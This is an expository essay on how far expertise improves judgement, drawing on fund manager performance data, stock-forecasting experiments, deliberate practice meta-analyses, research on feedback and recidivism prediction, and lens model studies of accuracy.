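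Atanasov and Himmelstein's ideal method for finding the best forecasters is to start with thousands of people, ask them at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. That works for next year's elections, but not for questions about the 2060s, because many of the forecasters will be dead by then. For long-range questions, organisers have to choose people by their short-term record or by how closely they agree with the crowd. Tetlock's data give some support to the first method, because people who did well on short-term forecasts also tended to do well on longer ones. The second method can reward people for sharing the crowd's mistakes, which nobody would discover for decades.

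## Fund managers: skill, luck and competition

Unlike most pundits, every fund manager has a record that anyone can check. An active fund pays managers to choose which shares to own. An index fund, or passive fund, buys all the shares on a published list, or index, such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies. A novice can earn close to the index's return by buying an index fund, so most research on fund managers uses that return to represent a novice's performance.

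### How many funds trail the index

S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500, publishes a regular scorecard of how many active funds do worse than their index. In the first half of 2026, 67% of funds that invest in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, 2026). In all of 2025, 79% did, the fourth-worst result in the scorecard's 25 years (InvestmentNews, *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate*, 2026). Results over short periods are noisy. Halfway through 2025, only 54% were behind, and *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2025* (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2025) described the industry as on track for its best year since 2022.

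The results are worse over ten years. *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty) reports that 86% of these funds trailed the S&P 500 in the decade to December 2025. *The Data on Active Large Cap Underperformance* (2025) puts the figure at 89.5% for the 15 years to December 2024.

The share of funds that trail the index would be higher over longer periods even if managers got no worse. Suppose a fund's costs make it lag the index by one percentage point a year on average, while luck typically moves each year's result by five points in either direction. Luck averages out over time but the costs recur every year, so the fund will trail in about 58% of single years, 74% of ten-year periods and 78% of 15-year periods.

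The scorecard also counts a fund that closes before the period ends as a failure. In S&P's data on the accounts that managers run for large institutions, only 63% of large-company accounts lasted the full ten years. Most of the others probably had poor results, so counting them is better than ignoring them, but some may have closed for unrelated reasons.

S&P has a financial interest in the results because it earns licence fees from index funds. But Morningstar (2026), which compares active funds with real passive funds instead of an index, reports similar results. Only 13% of active large-company funds in the United States survived and beat the average comparable passive fund over the ten years to June 2026.

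A better objection is that the scorecard gives a tiny fund as much weight as a huge one. *Active U.S. Funds Not Quite So Bad?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a draft paper by Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley that uses the share of active funds' assets instead. S&P's figures for institutional accounts suggest how much this matters. Over the decade to 2025, the average account invested in large companies earned 13.5% a year before fees, or 13.9% when weighted by size. The S&P 500 returned 14.8%, so weighting by size closes about a third of the gap.

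Fees explain part of the underperformance. When Ganti and colleagues added funds' expenses back to their returns, the share that trailed over ten years fell from 86% to 78%. Within Morningstar's categories, 33% of the cheapest fifth of active funds beat their average passive peer, compared with 20% of the most expensive fifth. The period may explain some of the underperformance that remains before fees, because a few giant companies did so well that any fund holding less of them fell behind.

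### A thousand managers with no skill

Even if nobody had any skill, some managers would have excellent records. If 1,000 managers each had a 50% chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 would beat it every year for five years. Over ten years, about 109 would beat it five years in a row at some point. Fees make these streaks rarer. If the chance each year were 36%, the scorecard's long-run average for large-company funds, about six of the 1,000 would beat the market every year for five years.

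Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 managers have real skill and win 60% of the time, while the other 950 still win 50% of the time. About four skilled managers and 30 unskilled ones will win five years in a row. An investor who picks one of these 34 managers has about a 12% chance of getting a skilled one, compared with 5% if she picks at random from all 1,000. That improvement is a weak reason to pay high fees.

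Funds repeat their success about as often as luck predicts. Of the American share funds in the top quarter in 2021, 0.46% stayed there every year through 2025, according to ETF Trends (2026). The figure would be 0.39% if each fund had a one in four chance of reaching the top quarter each year. Over the five years to 2024, fewer funds stayed in the top half every year than chance predicts. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* takes this as evidence of luck, but pure luck would have matched the chance rate. Perhaps funds that favoured one kind of company did well for a few years, then fell behind when investors began to prefer another kind.

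This kind of test can also miss real skill, because one year's ranking is mostly noise. A longer record is more informative.

### Simulating luck

In notes on the best-known study of long records, the economist Cochrane explains how the study separates skill from luck. Researchers can use the year-to-year variation in fund returns to calculate how far apart luck alone would spread the funds' long-run averages. If the averages are further apart than that, some managers must be better than others. For example, if luck moves each fund's return by five points a year, it will give 25-year averages a standard deviation of one point. If the actual standard deviation is 1.6 points, the part due to skill is √(1.6² − 1²), or about 1.25 points.

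Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, applied this idea to 3,156 American funds from 1984 to 2006. They first estimated each fund's alpha, its average return beyond that of a passive portfolio with similar exposure to the market, small companies and cheap shares. They then subtracted each fund's alpha from its monthly returns to create a set of imaginary funds that were as volatile as the real ones but whose returns reflected no skill.

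Next they drew 273 months at random from the period, allowing repeats, and estimated every imaginary fund's alpha in those months. They used the same months for every fund because funds that own similar shares tend to be lucky at the same time. After repeating this 10,000 times, they compared the imaginary funds with the real ones. The table shows each alpha divided by its standard error, so that a fund with a short or erratic record doesn't look exceptional by chance.

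| Position among funds | Imaginary funds with no skill | Real funds after expenses | Real funds before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (poor) | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After expenses, the real funds did worse than the imaginary ones at nearly every position, and only the top 2% did about as well. Even these fell slightly short when Fama and French also allowed for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising.

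Before expenses, the best funds did better than luck alone would explain and the worst did worse, so managers do differ in skill. Fama and French estimate that funds' true alphas (their returns relative to comparable passive portfolios, with luck removed) have a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year before expenses, and probably between 0.75 and 1.75. On that estimate, about 16% of funds have true alphas above 1.25 points and about 2.3% above 2.5 points.

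Expenses reduced the average fund's return by about 1.3 percentage points a year. If good managers charge no more than bad ones, roughly one fund in seven has a manager skilled enough to cover its expenses. Investors would struggle to identify these funds, because a manager with a true edge of 1.25 points a year, whose results vary by five points a year, would need 64 years before her average was two standard errors above zero. According to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*, two economists expect low-cost index funds to do about as well as a portfolio of the top 3% of active funds, since that top group includes lucky managers as well as skilled ones.

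### Could the simulations miss skill?

An earlier study by Kosowski and colleagues used similar simulations and found more evidence of skill than Fama and French did. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, conclude that both methods are flawed. Fama and French's method can fail to detect skill when some funds have large alphas, while Kosowski's finds skill too often when no fund has any. The true amount of skill is therefore probably between the two studies' estimates.

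The choice of method seems to matter little for typical managers. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (2016) applied both methods to British funds, and under either one the average manager failed to outperform after fees. Before fees, only the top 5% of managers did better than luck predicts under the earlier method, and none did under Fama and French's.

In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (2010), Laurent Barras, Olivier Scaillet and Russ Wermers corrected for funds that look skilled only by luck. If researchers test 1,000 unskilled funds and each has a 5% chance of looking skilled by luck, about 50 will look skilled. If 80 look skilled, about 30 of them probably are. With this correction, they estimated that about 75% of funds had an alpha of zero after expenses. They found a significant share of skilled funds before 1996 but almost none by 2006.

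This conclusion is more favorable to managers than Fama and French's. A manager whose alpha is zero after expenses has enough skill to earn back everything the fund charges, even though investors gain nothing over the benchmark.

The 75% may be too high, however. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) tested the method on simulated funds, and the method wrongly put 65% of those with alphas of plus or minus two points a year into the zero group. So there are probably more good funds than the method shows, but also more bad ones.

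### Why skill doesn't have to show in returns

Suppose an analyst correctly predicts that a company's profits will grow by 20%. If other professionals predicted this last week, they have already bought the shares and pushed up the price. Her knowledge earns her something only if it is better than the knowledge already reflected in the price. A novice who picks the same shares at random pays the same price, so he benefits from the professionals' research for free.

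Fund managers may have a great deal of absolute skill and still have almost no advantage over a novice, because professional trading keeps prices close to what companies are worth and the novice buys at the same prices. If every professional investor retired, prices would drift away from those values, and anybody with the professionals' knowledge could make a fortune. In clinical psychology, by contrast, a secretary doesn't get better at spotting brain damage when the psychologists improve.

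Competition also makes fund managers' feedback less useful. They see their results daily, but any signal that reliably predicts prices stops working once enough people trade on it. The same would apply to an AI system that rivals could also use. Even if all managers doubled their skill, they couldn't all beat the market. Active and passive investors together own the whole market. Before costs, passive investors earn the market return, so active investors as a group must earn it too, and one can beat it only if another falls short.

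Jonathan Berk and Richard Green proposed in 2004 that investors themselves remove whatever advantage a good manager has left. In their model, a fund becomes harder to run well as it grows, because large orders push prices up and the manager runs out of good ideas. Investors send money to managers with good records until the funds are so large that investors can expect no extra return from them.

| Manager | Edge before costs | Fund size | Cost of size | Fee | Investors' gain over the index |
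|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mona, at first | 4% | $100 million | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Mona, after new money arrives | 4% | $300 million | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Nils | 2% | $100 million | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The difference in skill between Mona and Nils shows in their fees, which are $3 million a year for Mona and $1 million for Nils. Their later returns make them look equally good.

Fama and French call the model attractive but think their data contradict most of its predictions. It predicts that investors break even after costs, while the funds in their study trailed comparable passive portfolios by 0.8 to 1 percentage point a year. It also predicts that active funds as a group beat the market before costs, which could happen only at the expense of other investors. However, the funds' combined alpha before expenses, weighted by size, was about zero. Perhaps money flows quickly to good managers but leaves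 bad ones slowly, in which case the model would describe Mona better than it describes the average fund.

Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015), argued that researchers should measure skill in dollars instead of percentages. They multiplied a fund's return above its benchmark, before fees, by the size of the fund. By this measure, after the new money arrives, Mona adds $3 million a year and Nils adds $1 million, although both beat the index by one percentage point before fees. Berk and van Binsbergen found that the average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and that differences between managers lasted up to ten years.

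For a fund of $648 million, the average size in Fama and French's study, $3.2 million is about half a percentage point of return a year. That is less than the typical fund charged, so investors could still lose money on average. The persistence is the more important finding, because lucky managers wouldn't stay ahead for ten years. But the dollar measure counts a small edge on a huge fund as great skill, so a small error in the benchmark for such a fund would look like a lot of value.

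### Professionals and students picking stocks

Experiments can compare people directly, without the effects of fees or fund size. Researchers were already studying whether expertise helps in 1930, when, according to Armstrong, the economist Garfield Cox found that it gave no advantage in forecasting share prices. Soon afterwards, Alfred Cowles checked the advice of 16 financial services and 24 publications and found that following it from 1928 to 1932 would have returned slightly less than owning the market.

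In 1972 Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein reported an experiment in which 72 people estimated the probabilities of different two-week price changes for 12 stocks. They received scores for their accuracy every two weeks for 20 weeks, but hardly improved. Only three did better than they would have by giving every range of price changes equal odds. Statisticians were the most accurate group, followed by stock market experts, business students, business teachers and bankers.

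Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991), in *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings*, tried to find out why more knowledgeable people might do worse. Their subjects were 14 undergraduates and 17 graduate students at the University of Michigan's business school. Neither group consisted of professionals, but 10 of the graduate students had worked in finance, compared with three of the undergraduates. Both groups forecast how the share prices and earnings of 31 companies would change in the first quarter of 1986, by giving probabilities to six ranges. They had ten days and could look up any information.

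The table gives the median student's Brier score in each group, with the scores of two simple rules for comparison. Each score covers all six ranges, and lower is better.

| Forecaster | Share prices | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Graduate students | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Equal odds for every range | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Frequencies from earlier quarters | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The last rule used only figures the students had in their folders. The graduate students' forecasts were less accurate than the undergraduates', mainly because they varied more from company to company in ways unrelated to the actual results. The graduate students probably believed they knew which signs mattered. An undergraduate who knows she can't tell the companies apart gives them similar forecasts, and so makes fewer large mistakes.

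The experiment covered only one quarter, which was unusual. Shares in about 61% of the companies rose by more than 10%, compared with 28% in a typical earlier quarter. When so many shares rise together, 31 companies provide far fewer than 31 independent tests. Professional analysts' forecasts for the same companies hint at how real experts would have done. Their average earnings forecasts had a correlation of 0.22 with actual earnings, too weak to distinguish from zero with 31 companies.

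In *Worse Than Chance?* (2004), Gustaf Törngren and Henry Montgomery asked stock market professionals and laypeople which of two stocks would do better over the next month. The professionals were right about 40% of the time and the laypeople about 52%. The professionals had expected to be right 67% of the time and the laypeople 59%.

The professionals' 40% was probably due more to bad luck than to bad judgement, since everyone who favours the same kind of company can do badly in the same month. If they really were wrong 60% of the time, a client could profit by doing the opposite of what they advised.

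## What practice and feedback add to skill across occupations

Fund managers see their results every day and some therapists see theirs every week, but neither group reliably improves with experience. One explanation, from the psychologist Anders Ericsson, is that doing a job is a poor way to get better at it, which could apply to almost any occupation.

### Work, play and deliberate practice

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer, 1993) divides the activities in a field into work, play and deliberate practice. Work earns money or other external rewards, while play is enjoyable for its own sake. Deliberate practice, which Miller, Hubble and Chow recommend for therapists, consists of activities designed to improve performance. A teacher typically sets the task, and the learner repeats it with full attention and immediate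 feedback.

In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches, perhaps one or two of which test a particular weakness. He can face several hundred pitches in three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher. Mistakes at work also have real consequences, so people stick to methods they already trust.

People who have stopped improving may still be far from their limits. In one study that Ericsson and his co-authors describe, typesetters with about ten years of experience improved their performance by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks after their employer introduced a bonus. A bonus would probably do much less for clinical psychologists, who can't count their correct diagnoses the way typesetters can count what they produce.

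Ericsson and his co-authors asked violinists to estimate how much they had practised since childhood. By age 20, the best group averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good group about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. The researchers concluded that differences in practice could largely explain differences in performance, without invoking innate talent.

### How much practice explains

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) tested this claim by combining 88 studies with a total of 11,135 participants. It counted any structured activity designed to improve performance as deliberate practice. A *Corrigendum* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2018) revised the results, and the table uses the corrected figures reported in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020). The last column converts these figures into the chance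 that the more practised of two random people in a field also performs better, assuming that practice and performance both follow bell curves.

| Field | Variation explained by practice, 2014 | Corrected figure | Chance that the one who practised more performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% | 66% |
| Music | 21% | 23% | 66% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% | 65% |
| Education | 4% | 5% | 57% |
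| Professions | under 1% | 1% | 53% |
| All | 12% | 14% | 62% |

Practice mattered more in predictable tasks. In the original analysis, it explained 24% of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. This only loosely fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people need a regular environment to learn from, because the researchers rated how much a situation can change while somebody is acting, not whether the available signs predict the outcome. A personality test, for example, doesn't change while a clinician reads it, but its results may still be poor predictors.

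The 2014 analysis offers weak evidence about professions because it uses only seven correlations from 321 computer programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. The average correlation between practice and performance was 0.05, and its p-value of 0.62 implies a confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.25. At the top of that range, practice would explain about 6% of the variation in performance.

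The figures for music and sports may be too high, because most studies asked people to remember how much they had practised. Practice explained 20% of the variation in performance when researchers interviewed people about their past practice, but only 5% when people or computers logged it as it happened. Successful performers may remember practising more than they did. People who find they are good at something also tend to keep practising it, so some of the correlation probably comes from skill leading to practice.

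### What counts as deliberate practice

Ericsson replied that most of these studies hadn't measured deliberate practice, and in a 2014 commentary he rejected 87 of the 88. Ericsson and Harwell were less strict in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019) but kept only 14 results: five from games, five from sports, three from music and one from a spelling contest.

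None came from the professions. Ericsson and Harwell call simply doing one's job "naïve practice", and they object that some of the professional studies counted hours spent on the wrong things. Researchers who studied football referees, for example, acknowledged that most of the referees' training was irrelevant to making accurate calls.

In the 14 results that remained, practice correlated with performance at 0.54, which means it explained 29% of the variation. Ericsson and Harwell then corrected for measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. They assumed that two estimates of the same person's practice would correlate at 0.6 and two measurements of the same person's performance at 0.8. Dividing 0.54 by √(0.6 × 0.8) gives a corrected correlation of 0.78, which would mean practice explained 61% of the variation.

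The estimate that practice explains 61% of the variance in performance depends heavily on assuming a reliability of 0.6 for the practice measure. Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had earlier put that reliability at 0.7 to 0.8. If the practice and performance measures both have a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.68 and practice explains 46% of the variance.

Hambrick and colleagues' main complaint is that Ericsson kept changing his definition of deliberate practice. He sometimes wrote that a teacher must design the practice and sometimes that performers could design it themselves. In 2014 he rejected several studies that he had previously cited as evidence for deliberate practice, including his own research on darts players and spelling contestants. Seven of the eight results that Ericsson and Harwell classed as deliberate practice in 2019 came from studies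 he had rejected in 2014. The new analysis found no significant difference between practice guided by a teacher (a correlation of 0.56 with performance) and practice people directed themselves (0.51), although Ericsson had called teacher-guided practice the gold standard. With so few results, though, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Others have since sided with Ericsson on the definition of deliberate practice. *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size* argues that individual tailoring is its most important feature, and that many of the pooled studies didn't measure tailoring.

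Hambrick and colleagues are probably right that practice doesn't explain most differences in skill between people. In one chess club, the players who became masters reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice before reaching that level. But Ericsson is right that the 1% figure for professions is weak evidence about what good practice could do there, because hardly anybody has studied good practice in professions. The counselling agency in Calgary where therapists improved is one of the few places that has tried something like it.

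### Years of experience

Employers often treat years of experience as a sign of skill. *A Meta-Analysis of the Criterion-Related Validity of Prehire Work Experience* (Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2019) combined 81 studies of whether people's experience before joining an organisation predicted how well they did there. The correlation between experience and job performance was 0.06, which means the more experienced of two new employees would do better about 52% of the time. Experience had a correlation of 0.11 with performance in training and was unrelated to how long people stayed.

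Experience may help more than these studies suggest. Researchers can study only people who were hired, and employers who hire someone with little experience have usually seen another strength, such as better qualifications or a good interview. That would hide some of the benefit of experience. The studies also mostly used crude measures, such as years worked or number of previous jobs, which don't distinguish ten years of varied cases from ten years of similar ones.

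The number of cases somebody has handled may be a better measure than accumulated deliberate practice. In a study of insurance sellers that Hambrick and colleagues describe, sales correlated 0.37 with the number of cases handled and 0.13 with deliberate practice. But good sellers may attract more cases, as good surgeons may.

Practice can eventually stop adding skill. Ericsson and Harwell describe a study in which older professional pianists had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours, compared with 17,927 for younger ones, but were no better. Older pianists who still practised 10 to 15 hours a week could match the younger ones on tasks typical of musical performance, and practice in the previous ten years predicted skill better than lifetime practice did. After music college, much of the older pianists' practice had gone into keeping the skills they already had.

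### How feedback teaches, and how it fails

Suppose a junior doctor in an emergency department sees a man with chest pain, decides a heart attack is unlikely and sends him home. To learn from this case, she has to find out what happened to him and compare it with what she expected. If she was wrong, she has to work out which sign misled her and give it a different weight next time. She can rarely tell which sign it was from one patient, so she has to repeat the process many times.

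Delay makes it harder to connect an outcome with the judgement that preceded it. If a clinician hears about a patient's heart attack a month after seeing him, she may have seen 300 other patients since. She may not remember how he described his pain or how sure she was, and other things could have caused the heart attack in the meantime.

Chance variation, or noise, can make feedback misleading. Suppose a doctor correctly judges that a man with chest pain has a 5% risk of a heart attack and sends him home, but he then has one. If she responds by admitting everybody with similar pain, the feedback will have made her judgment worse. *In One Word: Not from Experience* (1980), by the psychologist Berndt Brehmer, argues that people handle noise badly because they look for rules that always work. When a good but imperfect rule fails a few times, they drop it and try another. After several rules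 have failed, they tend to conclude that the outcomes are random, without considering that one of the rules may have been right most of the time.

People can learn false lessons when they don't see all the outcomes of their decisions. Robinson, Shalin and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters in Expert Performance*, note that emergency physicians rarely learn a patient's final diagnosis or outcome. They may hear something when a patient comes back, a specialist objects to an admission, or a laboratory result surprises them. A doctor who hears only about the patients who return will not know about those who went to another hospital.

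Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth's *Confidence in Judgment* (1978) shows how missing outcomes can make a bad judge look good. In an invented example, a manager hires 50 of 200 applicants. The company's training is so good that 80% of all the applicants would succeed in the job after taking it, so about 40 of his 50 recruits do. He concludes that he judges people well, but he would have done as well by choosing at random. He never learns that about 120 of the 150 people he rejected would also have succeeded.

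People can still learn some things without seeing final outcomes. Robinson and colleagues watched emergency physicians at work and found that fully licensed doctors adjusted how they worked out what each patient needed based on the case, the shift and the hospital, while trainees did not. This suggests that doctors keep learning after formal training, though the researchers didn't test whether the adjustments led to better diagnoses.

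### How many cases it takes to notice a weak sign

Even complete and immediate feedback can be too noisy for one person to learn from. Suppose 25% of patients with a certain sign get worse, compared with 20% of patients without it. If a clinician sees 20 patients with the sign and 20 without it, on average five of the first group and four of the second will get worse. Chance will erase or reverse this one-patient difference roughly 40% of the time, making the sign look useless or even protective.

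She would need about 2,200 patients, half of them with the sign, to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If she sees 200 new patients a year and learns what happened to every one, that would take 11 years. If only one patient in ten has the sign, she would need about 6,000 patients, or 30 years. If she also learns only half the outcomes, it would take 60 years. All this assumes she keeps perfect records and checks only one sign. People who rely on memory would need even more cases.

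Strong signs are much easier to learn. If the sign raised the risk from 20% to 60%, about 45 patients would be enough to learn it. Some of the signs that neonatal nurses use to detect infections may be this strong, which would help explain how they could learn them on the ward.

A hospital can learn much faster than any one member of its staff. Fifty clinicians who each see 200 patients a year produce 10,000 cases, so a hospital that collected the outcomes could detect a weak but common sign in under three months. Pooling cases in this way is a large part of a statistical formula's advantage over clinical judgement.

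### Experiments that varied the feedback

Predicting whether defendants will reoffend is a useful test of feedback because researchers can show people old cases and control how much they learn about the outcomes. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave online volunteers short descriptions of real defendants in Florida, including their age, sex and criminal record. Each volunteer judged 50 defendants and found out after each answer whether it was right.

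The volunteers were right 62% of the time on average. Their majority verdict on each defendant was right 67% of the time. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess risk, was right about 65% of the time on the same defendants. A simple formula that used only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues, in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), repeated an experiment in which volunteers predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and got nearly identical results under similar conditions. Algorithms beat the volunteers on all three of the other datasets they tried. The gap was especially large when volunteers got no immediate feedback. In some tests, the algorithms were right about 90% of the time and the volunteers about 60%.

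The feedback in these experiments was too brief to teach anyone which weak signs predict reoffending, since that would take thousands of cases, but 50 cases are enough to learn roughly how common reoffending is. If only one defendant in ten reoffends, predicting that nobody will is right 90% of the time. A volunteer who doesn't know the rate and can't tell the defendants apart may predict that half of them will reoffend, and will then be right only about half the time. After 50 answers with feedback, she will probably have noticed that most of the people she expected to reoffend did not. Feedback therefore probably helped mostly by teaching volunteers the overall rate.

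Judges often don't hear what happened to the people they released, so their situation is closer to that of the volunteers who got no feedback. A judge who remembers a few terrible cases may think reoffending is much more common than it is. Sending judges a yearly report on the defendants they released could correct that impression, even if it didn't make them excellent forecasters. However, the volunteers were laypeople, and neither experiment tested whether judges would respond to feedback in the same way.

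### The average and the top

Weak feedback holds back average and top performers in different ways. Average performers mainly need to know how common the outcome is and which few signs matter most. They can learn this from a modest amount of feedback or a good textbook. Without either, people can do worse than a simple rule, as the volunteers without feedback did.

Suppose that professionals in some field get 65% of cases right using only the strong signs, and 72% if they also use 20 weak signs. A trainee learns the strong signs from a course or from her first hundred cases, but each weak sign would take her years to learn, even with perfect records. Veterans will therefore cluster around 65%, only slightly ahead of new professionals, although the information available to them would allow 72%. Better feedback would widen the range of skill, because some people would learn more of the weak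 signs than others.

Some people still do better than others when feedback is weak, but more likely because of ability or training than experience. Hambrick and colleagues describe a study of 10,088 military personnel in 31 jobs, in which general aptitude test scores correlated 0.34 with hands-on performance early on. The correlation fell to 0.21 with another year's experience and then stayed about the same. So experience narrowed the gap between more and less able recruits but didn't close it.

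Weak feedback also makes the best performers hard to find. If a profession doesn't record outcomes, nobody knows which members are getting 72%, so the others can't study what those people do differently. Trainees will probably learn from whoever seems most confident or has worked there longest. Pooled records could also show who does best and which weak signs actually predict outcomes. A novice could then spend an afternoon learning a sign that a veteran would need 11 years to discover alone.

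## How much of the narrow gap comes from the task and the measurement

A profession can stay at 65% accuracy because its members never learned the signs that would take them to 72%, or because 65% is the best anyone could do with the available information. Comparing experts only with novices doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't rule out that the experts are much better than the novices and the researchers measured them badly.

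### Splitting accuracy into three parts

Psychologists who study judgement use an equation from the 1960s that separates the task from the person. It grew out of the "lens model" of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured the signs a judge can see, such as symptoms or test scores, as a lens between the judge and the fact he wants to know. In its short form:

accuracy = predictability × knowledge × consistency

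Accuracy is the correlation between a judge's judgements and the outcomes. Predictability, a property of the task, is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of the signs that best predicts them. Consistency is the correlation between the judge's judgements and the weighted sum of the signs that best predicts those judgements. Knowledge is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and it equals 1 when the judge weights the signs in the same proportions as the sum that best predicts the outcomes.

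Gus, the invented loan officer who predicted less accurately than a model of himself, weighted income and credit record exactly right, so his knowledge was 1. The best formula correlated at 0.82 with repayment, and Gus's predictions correlated at 0.74 with the formula that described them. His accuracy was therefore 0.82 × 1 × 0.74 = 0.61. He was less accurate than the best formula only because he treated similar applicants differently.

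The full equation adds a usually small term for valid knowledge that the weighted sum leaves out, such as news that someone has broken a leg.

The next table compares an invented novice and expert on two tasks. The percentages show how often each would correctly predict whether a case will be above or below average, if judgements and outcomes follow bell curves.

| Judge | Knowledge | Consistency | Accuracy if predictability is 0.5 | Accuracy if predictability is 0.9 |
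|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.28 (59%) | 0.50 (67%) |
| Expert | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.38 (62%) | 0.68 (74%) |
| Perfect formula | 1 | 1 | 0.50 (67%) | 0.90 (86%) |

The expert is more knowledgeable and consistent than the novice by the same amount in both tasks, but she is only three percentage points ahead in the unpredictable task and seven in the predictable one. Researchers would need about 3,200 judgements from each person to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller gap, and about 630 to detect the larger.

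Accuracy in weather forecasting varies a lot with the task. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists a study of four forecasters, two of them students, whose predictions correlated with the outcome at 0.96 for temperature but only 0.71 to 0.74 for rain and snow. In another study, seven meteorologists judged the chance of hail from radar scans, and the correlation was 0.43.

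### What 259 tasks show

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgements. The version published in 2008 counts 249 tasks. On average, predictability was 0.79, knowledge 0.81, consistency 0.80 and accuracy 0.55.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were not significantly more accurate than novices and scored lower on knowledge, at 0.68 against 0.83. But the experts' tasks were less predictable, and the experts seem to have used more information that the researchers had left out of their formulas. After adjusting for both, Karelaia and Hogarth found no difference in knowledge. The experts were then more consistent, but not by enough to make them noticeably more accurate.

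Statistical adjustments like these can't fully correct for experts and novices mostly doing different tasks in different studies. Kaufmann and colleagues found only one study that gave both groups the same tasks, the one with the four weather forecasters. In business, students seemed to beat professionals easily, with an average accuracy of 0.63 against 0.36. But one group of students forecast sales, with a correlation of 0.98, while some of the professionals predicted returns on securities (0.12) or which life insurance salesmen would succeed (0.13). When students forecast share prices, their accuracy was only 0.22.

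Across the 259 tasks, accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with knowledge, 0.52 with consistency and 0.40 with predictability. This is evidence against attributing the narrow gap entirely to the task. However, 208 of the tasks came from laboratories, where researchers can make a task as predictable as they like, so the figures are weak evidence of how predictable courts or clinics are.

Predictability and consistency were unrelated in the laboratory but had a correlation of 0.52 in the field studies. Perhaps people who work in a noisy environment keep changing their rules, as Brehmer's account of learning from experience would suggest. Noise would then lower accuracy both directly and by making people less consistent. If the consistency of the expert in the table fell from 0.80 to 0.60 on the unpredictable task, her accuracy would drop to 0.29, about the same as the novice's.

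### When the records are wrong

Suppose a hospital's records label patients as sick or healthy, and a random 20% of the labels are wrong. A specialist who diagnoses 90% of patients correctly will agree with the records 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and a student who diagnoses 70% correctly will agree 62% of the time. Measured against the records, the 20-point gap between them shrinks to 12 points, and even a perfect diagnostician would score only 80%.

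Random error in the outcome measure similarly shrinks correlations, multiplying each one by the square root of the measure's reliability. With a reliability of 0.64, the expert's 0.38 becomes 0.30, the novice's 0.28 becomes 0.22 and the perfect formula's 0.50 becomes 0.40. In the lens model equation, recording errors therefore lower the measured predictability of the task. Parole research has this problem because parolees who commit crimes without being caught are recorded as successes.

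Errors in the records can also make experts look more accurate than they are. In one study that Kaufmann and colleagues include, 13 physicians rated the severity of heart failure, and their ratings were scored against another physician's judgement, so doctors who shared that physician's mistakes would have scored well.

Kaufmann and colleagues corrected their results for several such flaws. Average accuracy rose from 0.39 to 0.45, and in medicine from 0.40 to 0.53. Students had been slightly more accurate than experts overall, at 0.40 against 0.37, but after the correction experts were ahead, at 0.47 against 0.46.

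Part of this increase doesn't help the experts' case, because the correction also removes the effect of the judges' own unreliability. Where a medical study gave no reliability figure, the researchers assumed that doctors' repeated judgements of the same case correlate at 0.73. Correcting for that alone would raise 0.40 to about 0.47, roughly half of the total rise. Patients receive the unreliable judgement, so for them this half reflects a real fault in the doctor rather than in the study.

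### Comparisons that hide skill

Many "novices" are trained students or junior colleagues, so a small gap between them and the experts doesn't mean the job takes no skill.

Professions also select their members, which hides the effect of whatever they select for. If aptitude correlates with performance at 0.5 among all applicants, and a profession admits only the top tenth by aptitude, the correlation among those admitted will be about 0.23. Something similar happened when Burgman and colleagues asked scientists to rate one another's expertise. Qualifications correlated with these ratings at 0.56 and 0.49 in two workshops, but at only 0.06 and 0.02 in two others where everybody had a relevant postgraduate degree.

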